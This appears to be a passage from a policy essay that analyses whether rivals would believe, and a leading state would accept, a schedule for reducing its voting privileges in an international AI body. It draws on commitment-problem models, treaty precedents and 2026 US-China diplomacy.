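The advantage that a month's lead gives also depends on how fast AI improves. With a six-month lead, a state's models can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as its rivals' models can if that length doubles every seven months, but 3.2 times as long if it doubles every 3.6 months. The leader could therefore lose votes when its lead falls from eight months to six, even though its practical advantage has grown.

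A two-way rule lets the leader's votes rise and fall with its measured lead. Under a one-way rule, each new measurement can reduce the votes but never raise them. The table shows both rules applied to the same invented series of leads.

| Year | Lead | Votes under the two-way rule | Votes under the one-way rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 months | 38%, veto | 38%, veto |
| 2 | 7 months | 34%, veto | 34%, veto |
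| 3 | 5 months | 30%, no veto | 30%, no veto |
| 4 | 8 months | 36%, veto | 30%, no veto |
| 5 | 12 months | 40%, veto | 30%, no veto |

The two-way rule fits the argument that a state should have more control while it has more at stake. But the leader would regain its veto when it pulls away, which is when other states most want protection from it. The leader would also always have an incentive to widen the gap, because doing so could win back lost votes.

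The one-way rule removes that incentive once the votes have fallen, but it makes measurement errors permanent. Suppose the true lead is always eight months, and each year's measurement is equally likely to be anywhere between six and ten. Each year, the leader has a one-in-six chance of a reading below 6.67 months, which would end its veto. Over five years, it has a 60% chance of losing the veto for good without any change in its lead. The leader would therefore dispute every low reading. Using a two-year average, or requiring two low readings in a row, would reduce the problem.

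Neither rule guarantees that the veto will end. If the lead starts at seven months and only grows, the leader keeps at least 34% of the votes under both. Drafters could fix this by lowering the 40% maximum by two points a year. The maximum would reach 32% on the fourth anniversary, ending the veto by then regardless of the size of the lead or any error in measuring it. A smaller measured lead could still end the veto sooner.

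If the body limits training and this slows the leader's developers while its rivals continue to catch up, the measured gap will shrink and the leader will lose votes because it complied. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that whether American companies can safely slow down depends on how large the gap would be if they did, and that today's gap is a poor guide to this. A treaty could suspend the vote calculation while the limits are in force, but then the leader could preserve its votes by keeping the limits in place.

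## Whether rivals would believe the schedule

A leader that pulls far ahead during its privileged years may no longer need to respect the date, formula or review that should end its veto. Other states can foresee this before they sign. Even a sincere promise might not persuade them, because the leader will have to keep it later, under different conditions.

### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight wars when a settlement would leave both sides better off. One of his answers is that they may be unable to make a settlement last. In his model, state A is growing stronger and state B weaker. In each period, A chooses how to divide whatever they are disputing, and B either accepts or goes to war. A's chance of winning a war rises from p₁ in the first period to p₂ in every later one.

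From the second period on, A will demand as much as B would give up without a fight. A can offer B everything in the first period, but it cannot bind itself to be generous afterwards. B therefore attacks in the first period if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where c is B's cost of fighting and δ is the discount factor, the value today of a benefit that arrives one period later. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, assumes instead that war destroys a fixed fraction of everything at stake. If that fraction is 20%, very patient states fight when A's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

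Powell found the same mechanism in studies of coups, civil wars and bureaucratic politics. It depends on four premises, all of which could hold for an AI body.

| Premise | In an AI body |
|---|---|
| The parties cannot bind themselves to a future division | No court can make a powerful state give up its veto, and one US Congress cannot bind the next |
| Each can use some form of power to secure a share for itself | The leader can leave and build alone, and a rival can race, sabotage or fight |
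| Using that power destroys some of the value | A race costs money and leaves less time for safety work, and a war would cost far more |
| The share each can secure changes over time | The leader's share may rise as AI speeds up its research |

Bargaining fails when the amount the leader could secure by acting alone rises far enough and fast enough. Suppose AI is worth 10 units a year and the discount factor is 0.9, so all present and future years are worth 100 together. By acting alone today, the leader could secure 50 and the rival 30, so cooperation saves 20. Next year the leader will be able to secure 80 alone and will accept no less, which leaves the rival at most 20, worth 18 today. Even if the leader also gives the rival all 10 of this year's units, the rival gets only 28, less than the 30 it could secure by acting alone now. If the leader's figure were going to rise only to 75, the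 best credible offer would be worth 32.5 to the rival, and the two could still agree.

In Powell's general condition, the bargain fails when

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

B is the total value, and M₁ and M₂ are what the leader and the rival can each secure alone. In the example, the left side is 72 − 50 = 22 and the right side is 20.

A declining privilege is a poor way for a leader that expects to grow stronger to reassure its rival. The leader would have to make concessions early, while the rival can still act against a bad deal. The schedule instead gives the rival the least voting power at the start and the most at the end, when the leader is strongest.

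Rivals would find a schedule for reducing or ending the leading state's voting privileges easiest to believe if they expected to catch up anyway, because they would then be strong enough to insist on the later terms. INTELSAT's other members similarly gained voting weight as their telephone traffic grew.

Statements of good intent do little to reassure rivals. In Fearon's model, B attacks even though each state understands the other's motives perfectly, because B "fears the peace it will have to accept" once A is stronger. Concern for reputation may not help either. A state that breaks its word normally suffers for it in later dealings, but Fearon describes an exception, which he compares to two gunslingers who would both prefer to live in peace. If one shot can remove the other permanently, the prospect of future dealings restrains neither. This comparison would apply to an AI leader only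 if it gained an overwhelming advantage.

These are models of war, and a state that distrusts a treaty can decline to sign it. They also treat each state as a single calculating actor. But the essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument directly to AI and concludes that pre-emptive war is a significant risk before one state develops superintelligence.

### What a rival would have to believe

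The following numbers are invented. They measure a rival's share of everything the body divides, including security, income and influence, so they are not vote shares.

If the rival stays out, it gets 25% of the value every year. If it joins, it gets 10% for the five years that the leader has its privilege and 50% from then on. If the leader breaks its promise to give up the privilege, the rival stays at 10% permanently. The yearly discount factor is 0.9.

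With that discount factor, the first five years carry 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of the weight in the rival's calculation, and all later years carry 59%. A deal that the leader keeps is worth the same as a steady 33.6% a year. A broken one is worth 10%. If the rival puts the chance of compliance at k, it joins when

10 + 23.6k ≥ 25,

which means that k must be at least 64%.

Lengthening the first phase quickly makes the schedule harder for rivals to believe. The last column of the table assumes that the chance of the leader becoming both able and willing to break its promise is the same in each year of that phase.

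| Length of the first phase | Lowest chance of compliance at which the rival joins | Highest yearly risk it can accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 42% | 58% |
| 3 years | 51% | 20% |
| 5 years | 64% | 8.7% |
| 7 years | 78% | 3.4% |
| 9 years | 97% | 0.4% |
| 10 years | It refuses even at 100% | None |

With a ten-year phase, even a promise that the leader is certain to keep is worth only 23.9% a year to the rival, which is less than it gets by staying out. The schedule fails because the reward comes too late. The longest phase the rival would accept, even with full trust, is about 9.3 years.

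A less patient rival would accept only a much shorter schedule. At a discount factor of 0.8, the limit is 4.4 years, so the rival would reject the five-year deal even with perfect compliance. Governments that expect AI to change the world within a few years might well discount the future that heavily.

The example overstates the value of staying out, because refusing to sign does not stop the leader from pulling ahead. If the rival's 25% would also drop to 10% after five years, staying out is worth only 16.1% a year. The rival then joins if it puts the chance of compliance at 26% or more, so it may join even with little faith in the schedule because its alternative is worse.

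### How much AI progress fits into five years

Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold each year. Starting from 27 hours, one more year at that pace would bring it to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Two years would bring it to 2,700 hours, more than most people work in a year. A five-year privilege would span almost 17 doublings, and nobody can say much about what AI could do by the end.

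METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If that rate held steady, five years would bring as much progress as ten years at the old pace, or 6.5 to 15 years given the estimate's range. Drafters who thought a five-year privilege reasonable in 2025 would now have to cut it to two and a half years to cover the same amount of progress. The estimate concerns one company, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret the evidence.

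Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, make the most dramatic forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, meaning roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Even the most bullish of them had previously given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. A five-year veto that began in January 2027 would last at least four years past the predicted milestone. Negotiating a treaty that quickly might also be impossible, since INTELSAT's permanent terms took four years from the first conference to their entry into force.

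The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but a functioning AI body might impose one by limiting training. Such limits would slow the shift in power and so make it easier to believe the leader's promise to give up its voting privileges on schedule. However, the leader could veto the limits while it still held those privileges, so a rival would want some of them written into the treaty itself, where they would need no later vote.

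Faster research need not produce a permanent lead. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he used to, but considers a self-sustaining explosion of progress "far from inevitable". A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research. This matters a great deal to rivals, because a lead that depends on computing power grows only as fast as new data centres, which other states can see and whose suppliers they can influence. Better algorithms could widen a lead quickly using existing data centres.

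In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects, although they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. They also see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's latest tests offer some support for the claim about this gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

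If they are right, a leading state in 2032 would still need trading partners, allies and time to put its technology to use, so it would have good reasons to keep its word. A schedule of several years could then be believable. But their argument applies best to whole economies. Armies and intelligence agencies could adopt a few decisive tools much sooner than hospitals or schools adopt new technology, and a state might need only those tools to break a treaty promise.

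A rival must decide whether to join before anyone knows whether AI's effects will come slowly or fast. Suppose it thinks the leader is 90% likely to keep its promise if they come slowly, and certain to break it if they come fast. Under the original five-year deal, the rival joins only if it puts the chance of the fast case below 29%. With a two-year first phase, it would join even if it put that chance as high as 49%. The shorter phase also leaves less time for the fast case to happen.

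### Rivals and allies

China is better placed to decline an American offer than any other state behind the leader, because it has its own advanced AI industry and can keep trying to catch up. Most American allies have no developer near the frontier, and many depend on the United States for their defence. Forethought argues that if the United States built AGI alone, countries outside the project would have comparatively little control over it or its benefits, and at worst would lose all their power.

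In the five-year example, an ally that could expect only 12% on its own would join if it put the chance of compliance at about 8.5%. Because an ally might sign with far less confidence in the schedule than a rival would need, allied signatures would be poor evidence that the schedule is credible. Allies that joined could also leave the rival with fewer alternatives. Forethought's plan would bar countries from all AI-related trade if they trained frontier models without permission. If this cut the rival's outside option from 25% to 15%, the chance of compliance it required would fall from 64% to 21%. The rival might then join, but it would have good reason to prepare for the promise to be broken. Lipscy's work on outside options suggests that it would also get poor terms.

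China has no known response to the idea of a temporary American veto. Its public position is that no single country should control AI governance. President Xi said in July that AI development should be a "symphony of global collaboration" and not a "solo performance", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. At the same Shanghai conference, Guterres said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) carried both speeches.

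The voting rules of the new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) fit this position. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, describes them in a commentary on its founding agreement. All members sit on a single Council, which decides by consensus. If every effort at consensus fails, a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting, provided at least two-thirds of all members attend. Each member has one vote, so China has the same voting power as Laos, even though China proposed the organisation and hosts its headquarters in Shanghai. Budget contributions vary by country but bring no extra votes.

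With the 29 original signatories as members, the quorum would be 20, and 14 votes would be enough to pass a proposal if only those 20 attended and all of them voted. Magliveras gives the figure as 13, which is just short of two-thirds of 20. If all 38 founding members that WAICO had by November ratified the agreement and voted, a proposal would need 26 votes, and China would need 12 partners to block it.

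The organisation can start work after only three ratifications. Two members would then form a quorum, and Magliveras warns that one vote in favour could carry a decision. That would require the other member present to abstain, since one vote out of two is less than the required two-thirds. Any member can leave on a year's notice.

China can say that it leads WAICO without claiming a veto there. It has given up little by doing so thus far, because WAICO does not control anyone's training runs. China also does not oppose special voting rights in general, since it has held a permanent veto in the UN Security Council for decades. Its choice of rules for WAICO is better evidence of how it wants to appear to developing countries than of what it would accept in a body that could restrict Chinese AI.

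That audience is growing. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam were among the states that signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). None of the original 29 signatories was a member of the European Union, and Magliveras expects the EU will never be interested, if only because it already has its own AI law.

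American allies have said less about who should hold power in an AI body. The leaders who called in September for mandatory testing and possible international oversight did not, as far as is known, say how such a body should divide its votes. No allied government has publicly said how large a share it would let the United States hold, or for how long. So the claim that allies would join a body with a temporary American veto rests mostly on the weakness of their alternatives rather than on any promise.

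### What could hold the leader to its promise

Automatic expiry closes off the leader's lawful ways of keeping its veto. It also makes a breach easy to recognise, because the other members need not argue about whether a review was fair or whether the leader's lead was measured correctly, so they can respond together more easily. But automatic expiry works only while the leader stays in the body and obeys its decisions. If the leader withdraws, the end of its veto no longer matters, because the decisions it might have blocked do not bind it.

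If the decision threshold is fixed, the leader can't raise it to protect its veto, as the United States did at the IMF in 1976. But the members could all sign a new treaty with different rules, and the leader might persuade them to do so by threatening to leave. Like automatic expiry, a fixed threshold offers no protection once the leader withdraws.

The first reduction helps more if it comes early, because the rival then gains something before the leader has become much stronger. Suppose the rival's share in the example rises to 30% after two years and to 50% after five. The table compares a rival stuck at 10% with one that can leave and get its 25% back, on the assumption that a leader that breaks its promise does so at the first increase.

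| Deal | Chance of compliance needed if the rival is stuck | Chance needed if it can leave and recover |
|---|---|---|
| 50% after five years | 64% | 42% |
| 30% after two years, 50% after five | 54% | 18% |

An early reduction and a way out let the rival test the leader's promise without risking much. If the leader took the first step but not the second, the rival would still have 30% from the third year on. That is worth 26.2% a year over the whole period, slightly more than staying out, so the rival could join even if it didn't believe the leader would take the last step.

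All of this depends on the rival keeping its outside option and on the leader being unable to reverse the first step. The leader could easily take back its votes by leaving the body, but the rival would keep any money it had already received and any engineers it had trained. A treaty that makes the rival stop training frontier models on the first day may leave it with no 25% to return to two years later. A rival would therefore want to give up its own programme in stages that match the leader's loss of votes.

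According to Fearon, a rising state can ease the commitment problem more directly if it can reliably transfer some of the sources of its power to the other side. It may want to do this to avoid a damaging conflict. In AI, the sources of power include computing power and the weights of trained models.

Forethought proposes putting half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries, and giving the leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder one part. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights, so the United States could not use them alone.

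The plan does not say how many founders must agree to use the kill switches. If any one founder can use them, a single hostile or panicked government could shut down the whole project. If all nine must agree, the United States can prevent a shutdown by refusing. American forces could also enter a data centre on American soil and disconnect the switch.

Split weights are hard to protect once the model is in use. To run the model, some machines must hold its weights in memory, and half of those machines would be in the United States. Special hardware might keep the weights hidden from the people who run it, but the other members would have to trust that hardware to withstand the state with the best AI. The rule of six also creates a sharp threshold, since the parts are useless until someone holds six, which give access to all the weights. Powell shows that bargains can survive a series of small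 shifts in power but may fail when one concession causes a large shift. Giving up the sixth part would be such a concession for the other founders.

Shared custody would partly survive an American withdrawal. The United States would lose the computing power abroad and, if the encryption held, the latest weights. But it would keep half the data centres, and probably many of the people who knew how to train the model, so it could train a replacement. The other founders would gain time, perhaps months, and would keep working computers of their own, which a voting rule would not leave them.

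None of this reassures China unless China also holds part of the weights or hosts some of the computers. A rival would see custody shared between the United States and its partners as a limit on American power over those partners, and might reasonably expect those countries to side with the United States in a crisis.

Supply-chain leverage is different because states can use it after the leader leaves. Forethought lists several threats other countries could make. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could withhold chips or chip-making equipment from the United States, or supply them to China instead. Countries could also close their markets to American AI products, forbid their citizens to work on American projects, or start their own joint programme, an "Airbus for AGI". China also has leverage because it refines most of the world's rare-earth metals.

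Forethought suggests these threats might not need to be very credible, because its plan requires little of the United States. That may be true when the United States is deciding whether to join on favourable terms, but it is less likely to be true at the end of the schedule, when the others are asking it to give up its veto. By then the threats would have to be believable, although the allies would lose export income and perhaps American military protection if they carried them out. Each ally would also be tempted to leave that to the others.

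Fearon notes that the weaker side has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight later, its bargaining power would not fall as the other side grew. The allies could try to bind themselves by passing laws that automatically stop exports if the leader misses a scheduled reduction. A government that wanted to give in could still seek repeal, but it would have to do so openly and win a majority in parliament.

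An embargo also works slowly, because the leader's existing chips would keep running. A leader that planned to break its promise could spend its privileged years buying extra chips and building its own factories. The threat of an embargo would then be weakest on the day the veto was due to end, so the allies would want the largest reductions in its voting privileges to come while the leader still needed their next shipments.

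## Whether the leading state would agree

A leader that intends to keep its promise will lose votes, which it could avoid by staying out. A firmer schedule makes that loss more certain, so the measures that reassure rivals also give the leader reasons to refuse.

### The five-year deal from the leader's side

In the earlier example, the rival got 10% of everything at stake for five years and 50% from then on. The leader therefore gets 90% and then 50%. Without a deal it gets 75% every year. At the same discount factor of 0.9, a promise that the leader keeps is worth

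0.41 × 90 + 0.59 × 50 = 66.4% a year,

which is less than 75%. The leader gains only if having no deal would shrink the total. If it would destroy a fraction d of the value, the leader signs when

66.4 > 75(1 − d),

which means that d must be at least about 11.5%.

The loss might come from duplicated spending, an accident caused by haste, or a war. It can also be a risk rather than a certain loss. A government breaks even if it thinks that racing without a deal adds 11.5 percentage points to the chance of immediately losing everything, or 19.5 points if the disaster could come only after the first five years.

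Such a loss also makes the rival easier to satisfy. If both sides lose 11.5%, the rival's outside option falls from 25% to 22.1%, and the chance of compliance the rival needs falls from 64% to 51%.

If a race would cause no loss, the two sides are dividing a fixed total. The rival joins only if it puts the chance that the leader will comply above 63.5%. A leader that is unsure what its own future governments will do joins only if it puts that chance below 63.5%, because breaking the promise would leave it with 90% permanently. Both would sign only if the rival thought compliance more likely than the leader did. Other states should therefore be suspicious of a leader that sees little harm in a race but is eager to sign.

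The next table varies the share the leader could get without a deal after the fifth year. Until then, that share is 75% in every row.

| Leader's later share without a deal | Loss needed before the leader gains | Chance of compliance the rival needs, ignoring any loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | It refuses even at 100% |
| 75% | 11.5% | 64% |
| 85% | 18.0% | 39% |
| 90% | 20.8% | 26% |

A growing lead makes the rival more eager to join and the leader more eager to stay out, while a shrinking lead does the opposite. Agreement would be easiest if each side were pessimistic about its own prospects, with the leader fearing that its lead will shrink and the rival fearing that it will grow.

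### What the leader could gain

A leader may care more about the early years. If its discount factor is 0.8, the first five years carry 67% of the weight and the deal is worth 76.9% a year to it. It therefore gains even if no value would be lost without a deal. A rival with a discount factor of 0.9 also gains, because it gets 33.6% instead of 25% if the leader keeps its promise.

This trade works only if the leader values early control, relative to later control, more than the rival does. If the leader wants early control because the first decisions about very capable AI will settle most later ones, the rival has the same reason to want it. The trade is more plausible if the leader has reasons the rival doesn't share, such as protecting its laboratories' secrets while the body is new, or reassuring its voters.

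The leader may also need the other states. Forethought argues that the United States depends more heavily on allies for AGI than it did for satellites. It lists better access to allied talent and resources, more influence over future AI development, and greater legitimacy among the possible benefits of a joint project.

The leading state can get some of these without giving up votes. American AI companies already take foreign investment, hire foreign researchers and buy chips made with allied equipment. Allies would get a vote in exchange for chips or chipmaking equipment only if they made supply conditional on it, and they have not done that.

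If the leading state fears that a rival will train dangerous systems or cut corners to catch up, it can't solve the problem by spending more at home, because a foreign government has to agree to any restraint. The leader therefore has the strongest reason to give up votes in exchange for restraint in a body that limits training, but that is also where it would most want to keep a veto.

### What postwar leaders did

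In *After Victory*, the political scientist Ikenberry (2000) studied states that came out of major wars far stronger than the rest. Such a state can dominate the others, withdraw from their affairs, or build institutions that restrain every state, including itself. Ikenberry argues that leading states increasingly tried to build such institutions after 1815, 1919 and 1945. They gave up some short-term gains so that other states would accept rules that would keep favouring the leader. The rules would also "limit the returns to power", so that a state that lost one dispute did not risk losing everything.

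This should appeal to an AI leader that thinks it is at its peak, since it can write the rules while its bargaining position is strongest. Ikenberry also asks why weaker states that expect the leader to decline would sign now instead of waiting for a better deal. A schedule that ends the leader's privilege offers them part of that better deal in advance.

The postwar leading states accepted some limits at the start and hoped the arrangement would last, whereas a declining privilege gives the leading state the most control at the start and the least at the end. Ikenberry notes that the United States after 1945 tried to bind other states while leaving itself as free as possible. It has never given up its IMF veto. His account therefore helps explain why a leading state would share decisions, but not why it would agree to a date for losing its votes.

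He also argues that a very large gap in power makes such bargains easier, because the leader has more to offer and the others have more to fear. The table above supports the point about the others' fear, but the point about what the leader can offer depends on whether it expects its advantage to last. An AI leader that expects to be much further ahead in five years has little reason to settle now.

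Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, doubts that institutions can limit a dominant state. Glaser (2019) develops this objection, arguing, like Fearon, that concern for reputation may not restrain a powerful state when the stakes are high, which is when weaker states most need protection. Glaser cites Britain and France after the Second World War. Neither government thought that a purely European institution could restrain a recovered West Germany, and both wanted American power in Europe instead.

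If Glaser is right, the leader gives up less by signing than the 66.4% figure implies, because it could break the promise if keeping it became too burdensome. For the same reason, other states would offer less in return for the promise. Glaser accepts that weak states may still join if the benefits outweigh the risks, if their alternatives are worse, or if they think the stronger state has little interest in exploiting them. Western Europe trusted the United States in this way when NATO began, but China has much less reason to.

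Glaser also points out that the Soviet Union was outside the American-led order. Ikenberry's best case, the order built in 1945, is therefore evidence about a leader and its allies, and much weaker evidence about whether a leader would promise votes to its main rival.

### Agreements made to be renegotiated

Governments often sign agreements without knowing who will gain most from them. One solution is to sign for a few years and then renegotiate. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has studied when governments do this.

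In Koremenos's model in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the less certain states are about how an agreement will work, the more they want a limited term and a renegotiation. They want these less when there is more "noise", meaning changes in outcomes that the agreement did not cause, because noise makes it harder to learn from the first term. Koremenos found that the model fits the negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had an initial term of 25 years. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she also predicts that states choose limited terms more often when they are averse to risk and less often when such terms are burdensome. A random sample of agreements strongly supported these predictions.

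Her later dataset covers 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004 on economics, the environment, human rights and security, drawn at random from the UN's treaty collection. One team coded the problems that the states faced and another coded the terms they chose, so that a coder's view of one would not influence the other. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) reports that about 60% of the agreements involved high uncertainty. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2020) reports that the typical agreement has an end date, as do just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones.

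An end date is therefore normal, and the leading state need not treat a request for one as an insult. Koremenos also argues that a time-limited promise can be more credible than a permanent one, because each state can see that keeping it for the whole term is in its interest.

Her coffee example is close to a declining vote share. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota, which also determined its votes. Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their dominant shares, while many African countries were expanding production and wanted shares that could change. Both groups could sign because the agreement had a limited term. The members changed the distribution in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share of the export quota fell from 39.2% under the 1962 agreement to 30.8% under the 1983 one, or about 0.4 percentage points a year.

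Brazil probably agreed partly because it needed other producers to limit their exports. The agreement raised coffee prices by restricting supply, which would not have worked for long if the growing African producers had stayed outside and sold as much as they liked.

This reasoning probably does not extend to AI. Renegotiation lets terms follow bargaining power, which in the coffee case was shifting away from Brazil. If an AI leader is stronger when the first term ends, a new negotiation may raise its share of the votes. Koremenos's findings support putting an end date on an agreement under uncertainty, but they do not show that states will agree in advance to reduce the strongest member's votes.

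The theory also requires that the second negotiation can still change the outcome. Brazil could not use a few years of high quotas to stop Kenya from ever growing coffee. If a few years of AI leadership could permanently keep a rival from catching up, the right to renegotiate would be worth very little to the rival, which would then want a very short first term or limits on the leader from the first day. The theory fits much better if the early advantage fades, as it did in coffee, but governments have to choose the terms before they know whether it will.

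AI capabilities also change quickly for reasons unrelated to a treaty, so after three years the members might still disagree about whether the body had made anyone safer.

A state that expects to grow stronger may itself want an end date. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) argues that such a state gives up future opportunities when it joins an agreement that is hard to leave. It will therefore often ask for a larger share of the benefits or an easier way out, such as a withdrawal or sunset clause. An AI leader with a growing lead would want the sunset clause to end the whole agreement, while its rival would want it to end only the leader's voting privilege.

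### Consent at home

The American president cannot ratify a treaty without the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can block one. Senators who supported this treaty would be voting for a scheduled loss of American control, which is easy to campaign against.

Congress can also approve an international agreement by ordinary law, with a majority in each house, and presidents make some executive agreements on their own authority. Among the 76 agreements in Koremenos's sample that included the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to involve high uncertainty and to have an end date. She suggests that governments may choose this form because it is easy to amend or replace. That flexibility would suit a trial period for an AI body, but rivals would notice that it also makes the agreement easy to drop.

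Congress also controls funding, and it used that power to delay both the IMF reforms and the transfer of internet addressing. If an AI body relied on a yearly American contribution, opponents could attack the schedule every year. Funding the body through fees on developers, like the charges INTELSAT's members paid, would give opponents fewer chances to do this.

A later president can withdraw the United States from an AI treaty. Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to decide a challenge from members of Congress. George W. Bush took the country out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Since 2016 the United States has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice. In 2023 Congress barred the president from withdrawing from NATO without a two-thirds vote in the Senate or an act of Congress. It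 could pass the same kind of law for an AI treaty, though a later Congress could repeal it and the courts might not uphold it.

Any five-year privilege spans at least one presidential inauguration, and some span two. If each incoming administration had an 80% chance of honouring the promise, the chance that two would both honour it is 64%, which is just enough for the rival in the example. The president who signs has more reason to agree because they get the privileged years, but a successor who has to give up the votes has more reason to break the promise.

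Private ownership complicates a leading state's decision to agree. Before negotiating over INTELSAT, the American government had to decide who would hold its stake. According to Forethought, the Defense Department preferred a private owner because it feared legislation would be slow, while the State and Justice Departments wanted public ownership. Congress settled the matter by creating Comsat.

In AI, companies already own the models, the data centres and most of the relevant knowledge. The government would need a law to make them obey limits set by an international vote. For a joint project, it would have to buy or license their systems, or take them and pay compensation. The companies might accept this in return for access to foreign markets or a single set of rules. But once the American veto ended, foreign governments could help decide what an American company may train, so the companies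 would have a strong reason to lobby against each reduction in American voting privileges. Comsat had much less at stake when it advised against giving INTELSAT legal personality.

### What Washington has said in 2026

The United States has been willing to talk to China about AI risk, but not to share decisions. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two presidents agreed at their September summit in Washington on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November. This was in addition to the AI safety channel, which is for warnings about incidents. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

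Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

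Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new limits and shifting politics in Washington would test the improvement in relations.

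None of these steps involves a vote, and neither government needs a veto because each can ignore an alert or stop sharing its test methods. The chip limits and Trump's remark about leadership also suggest that Washington is trying to keep its lead, not planning for its loss. Trump rejected global AI rules the same week, so the current administration seems unlikely to offer to give up votes in a body it does not want.

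Modest cooperation may even make the leader less interested in a stronger body. Suppose a race with no cooperation would destroy 15% of the value. The leader's outside option is then 63.75%, and it would accept the five-year deal. If a warning channel and shared tests prevent a third of that loss, the outside option rises to 67.5%, and the leader refuses, because it already has the part of the benefit that is easiest to get and hasn't given up any votes. Modest cooperation could still help in the longer run by showing each side how the other behaves, or by convincing Washington that the danger is greater than it thought.

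### Terms that could make the decline acceptable

A leader that rejects the basic deal might accept a softer one. The table estimates the value of four such changes in the five-year example. The estimates are based on the assumptions that the lasting veto is worth five points of the total each year after the fifth, and that the conditional version has a one-in-five chance of letting the leader lawfully withhold the reduction for good.

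| Terms | Loss needed before the leader gains | Chance of compliance the rival needs, ignoring any loss |
|---|---|---|
| Basic deal | 11.5% | 64% |
| Reduction after seven years instead of five | 5.5% | 78% |
| Lasting veto over a few security matters | 7.6% | 73% |
| Minimum of 60% of the value for the leader | 3.6% | 85% |
| Reduction conditional on the rival's compliance | 5.2% | 79% |

All four trade at about the same rate because, in this example, the rival loses whatever the leader gains. Lowering the loss that the leader needs by one point raises the trust that the rival needs by roughly two and a half points. A term helps only if the leader values it more than the rival minds it, or if it makes the leader more likely to keep the rest of the bargain.

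A later start is worse on both counts, because it gives the leader more time to pull ahead and adds to the number of elections before the promise falls due. It might still help if the leader's legislature needed time to pass laws, but that delay could be one year instead of several.

A minimum vote share would protect the leader from having its influence diluted too far as new members join. It could also let the leader block decisions, depending on the threshold for passing them. If decisions need two-thirds of the votes, a permanent minimum of 34% is a permanent veto. With a minimum of 30%, the other members would need about 95% of the remaining votes to pass anything the leader opposed, and with a minimum of 20%, they would need about 83%. Rivals could reasonably treat anything much above 20% as effectively a veto.

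Making reductions conditional on compliance is the fairest of these terms in principle, because the leader should not have to give up votes to a state that is secretly training forbidden models. But the leader probably has the best intelligence and could accuse a rival whenever a reduction was due. The US Commerce Department's power to decide whether ICANN was ready shows how long such a condition can delay a transfer. Drafters could let the reduction go ahead unless an independent panel found a serious breach, limit any suspension to six months, and withhold votes only from the state that broke the rules. The leader would then bear more of the risk that the panel missed a breach.

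A lasting veto over a few security matters looks the most promising. The leader might keep the right to withhold its model weights or bar inspectors from military systems. It could value these rights very highly, while rivals with secrets of their own might not mind much, especially if they got the same rights. The United States kept a similar protection when it gave up the Panama Canal.

"Security" could come to include almost any decision about AI. In the UN Security Council's early years, permanent members sometimes used one veto to establish that a question was not procedural and a second to block the decision. An AI treaty would need a closed list of protected matters and someone other than the leader to decide what falls within it. If the list included limits on training, the votes the rival gained after five years would not apply to the decision it cared about most.
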